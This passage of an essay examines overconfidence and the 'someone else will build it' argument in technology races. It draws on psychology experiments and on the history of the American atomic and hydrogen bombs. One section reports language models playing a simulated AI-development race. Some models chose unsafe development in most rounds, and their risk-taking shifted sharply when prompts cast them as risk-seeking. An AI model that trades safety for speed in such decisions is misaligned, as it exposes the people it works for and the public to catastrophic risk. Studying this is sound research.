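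In a follow-up, *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, Tappin and McKay asked whether people who feel morally superior behave differently. They ran two preregistered studies, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. In the first, one player could send up to 20 cents to a stranger. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the stranger decided how much to return. In the second, one player had 30 cents and could give any of it away. Each study recruited just over 820 people online, and the analyses covered nearly 370 in each deciding role.

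The people who felt most superior sent, returned and gave away about as much money as everyone else. The stakes were tiny, and Tappin and McKay had planned a sample large enough to detect a correlation of 0.15, so they could have missed a weaker one. Still, these people's opinion of their own trustworthiness was no use for predicting whether they would return a stranger's money. Other evidence is less discouraging. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* cites one study in which people behaved more morally after criticising someone else, and another in which people became more willing to help after hearing they had outperformed others on a task.

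The better-than-average effect also varies by culture, which matters when the rivals are countries. In 11 pairs of matched samples, Zell and colleagues found an effect of 0.98 for European Americans and 0.40 for East Asians. But three of those pairs included traits that collectivist cultures prize, and on those traits the two groups rated themselves above average to a similar degree (0.96 and 1.03). In *The psychological mechanisms of the better-than-average effect*, young Japanese adults rated themselves below average in competence but thought they had fewer moral faults than the average person. Each of two rival governments might therefore believe it is the more trustworthy side, even if only one also boasts of its skill.

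### Entering a contest against other confident people

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, tested how overconfidence affects the decision to enter a market. Players chose whether to enter, and the few highest-ranked entrants shared a prize while the other entrants lost money. Chance determined the ranking in some rounds, and players' scores on a test of skill determined it in others.

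More people entered when their pay depended on skill, and the increase was much larger among players who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. These players seem to have considered how good they were but overlooked that the others had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect.

People who start a company because they fear careless developers can make the same mistake. They may well be more careful than technologists in general, but some of their competitors will have entered out of the same fear. In the earlier example, entry cut the total risk by 3 percentage points. If half of the rivals that the entrant might displace are as careful as it is, the average gap in safety falls from 15 points to 7.5, and the benefit of entering falls to 1.5 points. An added risk of 2 points from acceleration, which the entrant thought worth accepting,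 now outweighs that benefit.

### "Someone else will do it" in the laboratory

Overconfidence explains why people might think they are safer than whoever would replace them. The replacement argument also appeals to people who make no such claim, because it can excuse an act they would profit from. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered people money to agree to the killing of a mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member agreed. A significantly larger share agreed in the groups, and a main reason was people's beliefs about whether their own choice would matter.

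Their reasoning may have been sound. Suppose each of the other seven members has an independent 30% chance of agreeing. The chance that all seven refuse is 0.7^7, or 8%, so one person's refusal will probably achieve nothing. But if the other seven do refuse, that person's refusal saves eight mice, so the expected number saved is 0.66, not much less than the one mouse a person saves by refusing when deciding alone. If each of the others has a 50% chance of agreeing, the expected number falls to 0.06.

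Glover's method of counting consequences would therefore give very different results in the two cases, solely because of a guess about what other people will do. Someone who wants the money has a motive to guess that others are likely to agree. That guess can also be self-fulfilling, because anyone who agrees on the grounds that somebody else will adds to the number who agree.

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, studied when people use the excuse that someone else will act if they don't. Participants were more likely to take a selfish action if someone else could take it instead, but only when no social norm marked the action as immoral. This suggests that the excuse is most persuasive in fields where people have not yet agreed that building the technology is wrong. A strong norm might weaken the excuse without changing anyone's estimate of the risks.

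Both experiments are an imperfect comparison with builders, because participants stood to gain personally and none could claim that they would do the harm more carefully than their replacement. A builder who believes he is breaking a norm for everyone's good may be harder to restrain than a participant motivated by a few euros.

### A race between pairs of strangers

The excuse experiments involve a single choice, but in a technology race each side can respond to the other over time. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each player played a company in a technological race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5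 steps. Each then saw the other's choice.

Each player earned one unit per round if both played safe and two if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

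Unsafe moves also exposed the winner, and only the winner, to a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under these rules, two players who always play safe in a nine-round race would earn 59 units each. Two who always play unsafe could each expect 61.2 if the maximum risk is 10%, 27.2 if it is 60% and 6.8 if it is 90%. A player who always plays safe against a rival who always plays unsafe would get 5.4. So at the two higher risks, both players do much better if both play safe, but neither wants to be the only safe one. Two-firm pacing has the same structure when the hazard lies between Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs.

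The rules also make it attractive to play unsafe briefly. One unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and it carries only a 10% chance of a setback even when the maximum chance is 90%. This may help explain why the maximum mattered so little.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. They also expected players' appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

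Players in the 10% group, which was added later, were somewhat less safe, choosing unsafe development 64% of the time. (One figure caption has this difference reversed.) The comparison is imperfect because the three groups' data were collected at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group.

The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. They ran regressions on 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward. The strongest predictor of an unsafe move was the opponent's last move. In the simplest regression that accounted for earlier play, the odds of an unsafe move were 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

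Even this result is less certain than it looks. The preregistered regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. There, the effect of an opponent's unsafe move on someone who had just played safe shrinks by more than half and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their estimates as the causal effect of one move on the next.

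The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is even weaker. It comes from two versions of the fullest regression, and in both the estimate applies to rounds that follow safe play by both players. When the regression includes each player's first move, falling one step further behind raises the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%, but the effect is barely significant (p = 0.048). When the regression leaves out the first move, the effect is not significant (p = 0.113).

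By contrast, among players who had just played unsafe, the summed coefficients suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to play unsafe again than those who were behind, whatever the opponent had done. Fernández Domingos and Han report no significance test for this sum, but it is hard to reconcile with their title, which says that falling behind "drives" unsafe development.

The game's rules may also have produced some of the effect. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was far behind had little to lose by taking risks, while a leader had a reason to stop. In a real race, a disaster caused by a losing company's product could harm that company and everyone else.

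### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game in August 2026. Fernández Domingos and Han are co-authors, so this is not an independent check on the human results. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 56% for humans.

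The table below gives the share of unsafe moves at each maximum risk for the five language models for which Pham and colleagues reported this breakdown. The human figures exclude the first round. The last row comes from an evolutionary model, a simulation in which players tend to copy whichever simple strategy earns more.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
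| Humans | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

People's choices changed far less sharply with risk than the evolutionary model predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the human averages only with model settings that gave earnings very little influence on what players copy. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, did switch sharply, playing unsafe on nearly every decision at the lowest risk and on almost none at the highest.

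GPT-5.4-nano played much like the humans on average, but its sequences of moves were often different. Pham and colleagues sorted the races by their sequence of moves and found 11 common patterns. Human players appeared in all 11, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of them.

Human players' appetite for risk had almost no correlation with how often they played unsafe (−0.015). Instructions had a much larger effect on language models. When Pham and colleagues described a model's character as risk-seeking instead of cautious, its share of unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

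It is also unclear how well the language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Simulated races between language models are therefore a poor guide to what human rivals would do. They are a better guide to what might happen if companies handed such decisions to AI agents, though the outcome seems to depend heavily on which model a company uses and how it words the instructions.

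### From volunteers to executives and governments

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers, but Zell and colleagues found the better-than-average effect equally strong in student samples (0.77) and in others (0.78). The effect weakens with age, from a predicted 0.88 at 20 to 0.66 at 45, but even 0.66 would mean that about three quarters of 45-year-olds place themselves above average.

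Executives might be more or less biased than other people of their age. They have advisers and critics who can correct them, and they have more to lose from a mistake than a volunteer in an experiment does. But they also have to persuade investors and recruits that their company is special, and they may come to believe it. They also get little useful feedback about catastrophic risk. A company that has never caused a disaster cannot tell from its record whether its next system carries a risk of 1% or 25%.

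The experiments apply less directly to governments. A state forms its view of a rival from intelligence reports and arguments between departments, whereas the players in the race experiment saw every move their opponent made. The players also risked a few pounds of their own money, while a government that races puts other people at risk. The experiments make it plausible that officials would judge their own side too favourably and answer a rival's risky move with one of their own, but they give no basis for estimating how often this would happen or how great the danger would have to be to stop it.

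A survey could measure the safest-developer belief by asking staff at several AI companies which company is the safest. Suppose equal numbers of staff respond from each of five companies, and half of all respondents name their own employer. At most a fifth of respondents can work for the safest company, so at least 30% must be wrong, whichever company is safest. The answers would have to be anonymous, since employees have reasons to praise their employer even if they don't believe the praise.

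## The American atomic bomb and the fear of a German one

Unlike the players in the laboratory race, the physicists who asked for an American atomic bomb in 1939 knew almost nothing about their German rivals and had to guess what they would do. The Allies later captured the German scientists and their papers, so historians can compare that guess with what was happening in Germany at the time.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission quiet

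In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. If each split released two or more new neutrons, these could split further nuclei in a chain reaction and release enormous energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about such a reaction since 1933. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard responded by asking other physicists not to publish. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be prudent, but to Fermi this meant playing down a chain reaction he thought unlikely, and to Szilard it meant assuming that one would work.

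In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was also studying fission, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, but Szilard had persuaded Fermi to have their papers held back.

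On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French a fuller plan. Physicists would send papers to journals to establish who discovered what first, the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its work, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. In early April Joliot replied that he would publish.

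Weart gives several reasons for the refusal. Joliot believed in the open, international fellowship of science, and he thought that nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop that power. He could not believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. He also expected the private manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. An American news release had wrongly credited the Washington group with his discovery, which made it look as if the secret was already out.

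Much of this was the replacement argument applied to publishing. The argument was weaker than Joliot realised, because the only other group doing similar experiments, at Columbia, had offered to wait. But Fermi's letter had given him good reason to expect the opposite.

On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). This convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Three German scientists wrote to their government about it, and Weart credits the French paper with setting off official research in Germany and Britain, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. German physicists could probably have made the measurement themselves before long, so the pact might have gained only months. Still, Germany was about to start the programme Szilard feared, partly because his attempt to prevent one had failed.

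### What later secrecy kept from Germany

Szilard had more success in keeping results secret in 1940. A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption and found it was very low, which made graphite a practical choice. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, took Szilard's side and it stayed secret.

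In Germany, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured graphite and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans turned to heavy water but never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure for carbon's neutron absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

That may overstate what secrecy achieved. Mark Walker, a historian of the German programme, points out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the bad result to impurities in the graphite, and that army officials judged heavy water cheaper than very pure graphite. If so, they would have learned little from the American figure. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have been a long way from a bomb, which needed industrial plants on a scale that the German government never approved.

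Secrecy also had gaps. Szilard persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. But in June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step in making it. The following month Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested in a secret German report that a reactor could produce a new explosive element. American physicists, led by Gregory Breit, set up a committee to screen all fission research before publication only after the Berkeley paper had appeared.

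In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He inferred from this silence that those countries must be trying to build a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. It is harder to tell what the Germans concluded. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found almost nothing published on the question and warned that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that it knew nothing of the American one.

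Szilard's efforts to keep results secret worked best when few people had to agree. The graphite figure stayed secret because only one laboratory had it and a senior colleague insisted on withholding it. A single refusal had been enough to defeat his 1939 plan, as the unilateralist's curse (Bostrom et al.) would predict.

### Asking for an American bomb

When the pact failed, Szilard turned to the American government. He and other refugee physicists drafted a letter to President Roosevelt. Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939, and the financier Alexander Sachs delivered it that October. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and he asked the government to set up an official link with the physicists and help speed up their experiments. He also wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that scientists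 in Berlin, where Weizsäcker worked, were repeating American uranium research.

Neither fact showed that Germany was building a bomb, but the suspicion was sound. The German army started a uranium project in September 1939.

The American committee that Roosevelt set up did very little at first. In Britain, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in March 1940 that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. They saw no defence against such a weapon except the threat to reply in kind, and they urged Britain to start work even if it never meant to attack with one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who later joined the project at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, reasoned the same way. In a 1985 passage quoted in The Independent, he recalled fearing that someone would put the idea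 of a bomb into practice, while "the thought that I would do it did not occur."

Almost everyone on the Allied side would have agreed that a bomb was more dangerous in Hitler's hands than in Roosevelt's. The gap between r and h in the entry inequality was as large as it is ever likely to be. But the case for building the bomb also assumed that Germany would finish one, which was doubtful.

### What the Allies knew, and when

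The fear peaked in mid-1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production. On 22 June Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research. He argued that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943." Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed that equally good scientists would reach the same conclusions, and his alarm also supported his request for faster work on his own project.

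Compton was roughly right about how much the Germans knew, which was most of what the Americans knew, but he was wrong about their decision. At about the same time, they decided that a bomb would take an immense effort, that Germany lacked the resources for it, and that nobody else was likely to succeed during the war either. They went on with a modest reactor project.

Nobody in Washington could then correct him. According to *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks review of a book by the historian Vince Houghton, scientists close to panic persuaded Bush to start an atomic intelligence programme only that summer. The programme faltered until September 1943, when the Manhattan Project, the organisation building the bomb under General Leslie Groves, took it over. The United States had therefore committed itself to a race more than a year before it had a serious means of finding out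 whether Germany was trying to build a bomb.

The British had better sources. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, claims that they knew by the summer of 1942 that Norwegian heavy water was going to only two addresses in Germany, a sign of exploratory research, and failed to tell the Americans. This would have been suggestive at most, since an early bomb programme might look the same. By the end of 1943 the British had stronger evidence. They had a spy in German scientific publishing, they saw no sign of industrial plants, and they could follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading atomic physicist, too easily for someone working on a secret bomb. They concluded that the German work was not leading to a bomb and told the Americans.

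Groves was not persuaded. In January 1944 he wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, Britain's senior military representative in Washington, that he agreed a German weapon was unlikely. But he could not accept this as final until someone explained away both the reports that Germany had enough raw material and its scientists' early interest in the problem. Such a standard would have kept almost any programme going, because failing to find a secret project never proves there isn't one.

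Other officials were already changing their language. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same people that it *had been* in a serious race at the start.

### What Alsos found

To settle the question, Groves and Bush sent a mission code-named Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a dissertation based on the project's records, describes how Colonel Boris Pash led the soldiers and secured the targets, while the physicist Samuel Goudsmit judged what they found. Goudsmit knew many European physicists personally. He knew nothing about the progress of the American bomb, so he could not reveal it if the Germans caught him.

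The early evidence was mixed. In Paris in August 1944, Joliot said the Germans had made little progress, but Goudsmit thought Joliot had no idea what was happening there. In Brussels the next month, the team learned that Belgium's main uranium company had sent Germany more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium during the occupation. A supply that large was good reason to worry about the German programme.

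The mission entered Strasbourg on 25 November. Weizsäcker and the other main targets had fled but left behind papers, including ordinary letters and memos between colleagues that meant little to anyone but a physicist. The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023), which reproduces a passage from the historian Rick Atkinson, quotes the secret assessments that followed. The Germans had "made practically no progress" towards a bomb, and the team found no uranium work on a production scale. Although the project was supposed to be urgent, its scientists had needed a special certificate to buy two slide rules. Pash reported that the Germans were still behind where the Americans had been in early 1941.

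Groves wrote to the Allied supreme headquarters in Europe that the papers were the most complete and dependable information yet, and that they tended to confirm that the Germans were behind. Houghton credits Groves's organisation with convincing the American leadership that there would be no German bomb. Other records suggest that this took longer. Goudsmit wanted further confirmation, and Groves seems to have had some doubt until the Allies seized the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit, years later, calling the Strasbourg evidence irrefutable and noting that it came eight months before the first American test.

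Groves controlled who heard the news that Germany had no bomb. Scientists at Los Alamos seem to have worked out by the end of 1944 that Germany was no longer the target, but nobody in charge asked them to reconsider the project because of it. In his memoir, Goudsmit recalled telling an army officer it was wonderful that the Germans had no bomb, since the Americans would not have to use theirs. The officer replied that if the Americans had such a weapon, they would use it.

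### Rotblat leaves and the others stay

Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, he wrote that his reason for being there ended once it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb. He had also been shocked in March 1944, when Groves said at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies.

Historians have questioned parts of Rotblat's account. Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012) reports that Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, argues that officials partly pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship, and during a dispute over French scientists, removing anyone who was not British suited the head of the British team. Rotblat had also warned that his account left out personal matters, and his wife was missing in Poland. In *The physicist who fought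 war and cancer*, Brown (2025) calls the departure far more complicated than Rotblat's version, "but no less noble." The abstract of *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers in the archive contradict parts of his account.

The remark attributed to Groves is easier to believe, because he testified in 1954 that he had come to see Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge in 1942, and had run the project on that basis.

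Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the theory was right, and wanted to wait for the test before debating how to use the bomb. Others expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to leave the decision to others.

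J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, gave a fuller list of reasons for building the bomb in a speech to its scientists in November 1945. He said the fear of an enemy bomb had faded somewhat as victory became certain. He also mentioned curiosity, adventure and the view that the world ought to know such weapons were possible so that it could deal with them. Finally, he said people had felt that atomic weapons were less likely to lead to disaster if the United States developed them than if anyone else did. This last reason was nearly a pure statement of the safest-developer belief, and it no longer depended on the fear of a German bomb.

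Other recollections suggest that many people never consciously chose a new reason. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, said decades later that he had joined because of the Germans and should have reconsidered when Germany was defeated, but "I simply didn't think." Robert Wilson, who led Rotblat's group, said he would like to think he would have stopped and walked away, but that the idea never came up. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder than in the months after the German surrender.

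The government was already considering Japan as a target by May 1943, when a committee overseeing the project discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In September 1944, two months before Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration." The project's cost added to the pressure on the government. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior adviser to Roosevelt, warned that the project had cost nearly two billion dollars and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if it failed.

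Some scientists objected before the bomb was used. In July 1945 Szilard and dozens of colleagues in Chicago signed a petition to President Truman. They argued that the danger which had justified the work had passed with Germany's defeat, and asked him not to use the bomb on Japan unless the terms of surrender had been made public and Japan had refused them. The petition probably never reached him. In August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing well over 100,000 people. Japan had no atomic weapons and had not been the reason for building the American bomb.

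### Whether the fear should have been reviewed

It was reasonable in 1939 to believe that Germany might build a bomb. Fission had been discovered in Berlin, German scientists alerted their government within months, and the two sides were in similar positions until 1942. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail, but he could not have known that when he signed the letter to Roosevelt.

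Groves's caution in early 1944 is also defensible. Even if the British evidence had cut the chance of a German bomb to 2%, continuing would have been worthwhile as long as facing a German bomb without having one was more than fifty times as bad as the costs and dangers of continuing. The same fear of being caught unprepared drove Allied work on biological weapons. But this reasoning no longer applied by May 1945, when there was no chance of a German bomb.

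American officials did re-examine the belief that Germany might build a bomb first. Groves sent Alsos to test it, and in June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that the emphasis of the programme would shift if the target were Japan. But nobody decided in advance what to do if the findings were reassuring. The intelligence effort existed to warn of German success, and Groves, who received its reports, was also responsible for finishing the bomb. When Rotblat concluded that Germany would not build a bomb and decided to leave the project, security officers forbade him to tell his colleagues why.

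A scheduled review might well have approved the project again, because Japan was still fighting and Roosevelt and Churchill had already considered using the bomb against it. But the government would have had to justify a weapon against Japan, and perhaps against the Soviet Union, on its merits. The scientists who had joined only to deter Hitler could then have decided whether they accepted the new purpose. Saunders's advice to write down stopping conditions beforehand is meant to keep a project's purpose from changing in this way without a new decision.

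Rotblat later came to doubt even the original reason. According to Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he decided that deterrence would not have worked on Hitler, because Hitler would have used the bomb whatever the consequences. After the war Rotblat proposed a moratorium on nuclear weapons research. The left-wing physicists Patrick Blackett and Cecil Powell objected that this would leave the United States with a monopoly. A freeze favours whoever is ahead, and the Soviet government soon had the same objection to an American plan.

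### The "sacred trust"

On 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Truman thanked God that the bomb "has come to us, instead of to our enemies." In a speech on 27 October he called American possession of it "a sacred trust" and said that the world knew the United States would not violate it. The belief that the bomb was safest in American hands had survived Germany's defeat. It now rested on American good character, and people are especially unreliable judges of their own character.

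American experts disagreed about how long the United States could act as sole trustee of the bomb. Bush and James Conant, another leader of wartime research, had told Stimson in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. Groves thought it might take the Soviet Union as long as 20 years, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. According to *A tale of openness and secrecy* in Physics Today, the scientists' movement that grew out of the Manhattan Project argued that there was "no secret to be kept" because the laws of physics were open to everyone.

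American officials did consider whether to share control of the bomb or rely on their monopoly. Stimson urged Truman in September 1945 to approach the Soviets directly, warning that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen their distrust. The next spring, a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run all dangerous plants. Countries would then have no lawful reason to operate such plants themselves, which would make cheating easier to spot.

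Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, after inspection and control were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before setting up inspection and control, and he refused to give up the veto. In December the United Nations' atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

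Each government offered to restrain itself only if the other took the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to open their territory and stop their programme while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have had to disarm before they could check what the Soviets were doing. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm.

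Critics blame the failure of the talks on Baruch's demands that violators be punished and that no country be able to veto the punishment, which Acheson thought unwise. Softer terms might have kept the talks going, but probably would not have produced an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and was unlikely to admit foreign inspectors. The Americans also had less reason to compromise if they expected their monopoly to last for many years.

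They had little evidence for that expectation. Houghton found that the government let its wartime atomic intelligence organisation fall apart because its leaders assumed they had plenty of time to rebuild it. Analysts often based their forecasts on how long the work had taken in America and Germany, with no information from inside the Soviet Union. Officials settled on 1953 as the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. Americans underestimated Soviet ability without good evidence, just as they had earlier assumed that the Germans were as determined as they were.

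The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and about when Bush and Conant had predicted. The American project had sped up the Soviet one. The attack on Hiroshima gave Stalin a reason to hurry, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviets, had given them the design they copied. Truman announced the test on 23 September, and within weeks his advisers were arguing about whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb.

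## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb, or "Super", would get most of its energy from fusing light nuclei, such as those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An atomic bomb would supply the heat to start the reaction. Deuterium is cheap, so designers could make the explosion larger by adding more of it. American physicists had been thinking about it since 1942, but nobody knew how to make such a bomb work.

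McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the debate in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The first recorded proposal for an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb came on 5 October 1949 from Lewis Strauss, one of five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear work. He had in mind something on the scale of the wartime project and wrote, "That is the way to stay ahead." The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez soon pressed for the same thing, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired and whose members included Conant, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi.

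### The advisers' report

Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) met in Washington and finished their report on 30 October. They favoured making more material for atomic bombs, adapting the bombs for battlefield use, and testing "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion makes a fission explosion more efficient. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", within five years. But none of them would endorse such an effort, and all eight hoped the world could avoid the weapon altogether. They disagreed about what the United States should promise.

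Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex calling for an unqualified commitment not to build the hydrogen bomb. They expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area. They argued that its only use would be to destroy vast areas and kill huge numbers of civilians, and warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide." They thought the United States could set an example by not building it, and so put some limits on total war.

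Fermi and Rabi wrote a separate annex, which called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say publicly that it was wrong to start developing it and, at the same time, to invite other countries to pledge not to build one. The pledge would need no inspectors, because nobody could be confident of such a weapon without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test. The main report records that some members wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet reply. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), Fermi reluctantly concluded that the United States would have to build the weapon if the Soviets did.

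The majority therefore proposed unilateral restraint, while Fermi's position was closer to conditional restraint. Both sides argued in their annexes that if the Soviets built a Super and used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The majority added that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from starting their own.

The claim about retaliation is more plausible than the difference in energy suggests. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousandfold increase in energy increases the area only a hundredfold, which matches the committee's figures. Much of that area would also be wasted on any target smaller than a large city.

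Galison and Bernstein show that Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945, and supported it again from 1947 until the autumn of 1949. As late as 21 October, Oppenheimer said that exploring the weapon was unavoidable. Bundy suspected that disgust at the lobbying by Teller, Lawrence and Strauss pushed Oppenheimer into a more sweeping position than he would otherwise have taken. Conant opposed the Super partly because he thought the country needed conscription and conventional forces more, and that relying on the Super would distract from them.

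### The case for going ahead

Teller had made the replacement argument to Fermi four years earlier, in a letter of October 1945 that Galison and Bernstein quote. He wrote that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it," and that Americans could only delay it by some years. He also thought that international control would be more stable if governments knew the full extent of the danger.

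The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, made a similar case to President Truman. They argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. Strauss later said that if the United States had waited for a Soviet test, it might never have had time to catch up.

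This reasoning differs from the case for the wartime bomb. The Joint Chiefs argued that if both countries had the Super, each would deter the other from using it. Hardly anyone expected the United States to keep it out of Soviet hands by finishing first. The second builder was supposed to reduce the danger from the first, whereas in the earlier example of two builders who both finish, the second only added another source of danger. The committee accepted the logic of deterrence but thought atomic bombs already provided it.

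The commissioners split three to two against a crash programme. Truman then asked for advice from Dean Acheson, now secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense; and David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission and sided with the scientists. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why Stalin would follow an American example. Bundy, who later became a friend of Oppenheimer's, conceded that neither scientist ever gave solid reasons for thinking he would.

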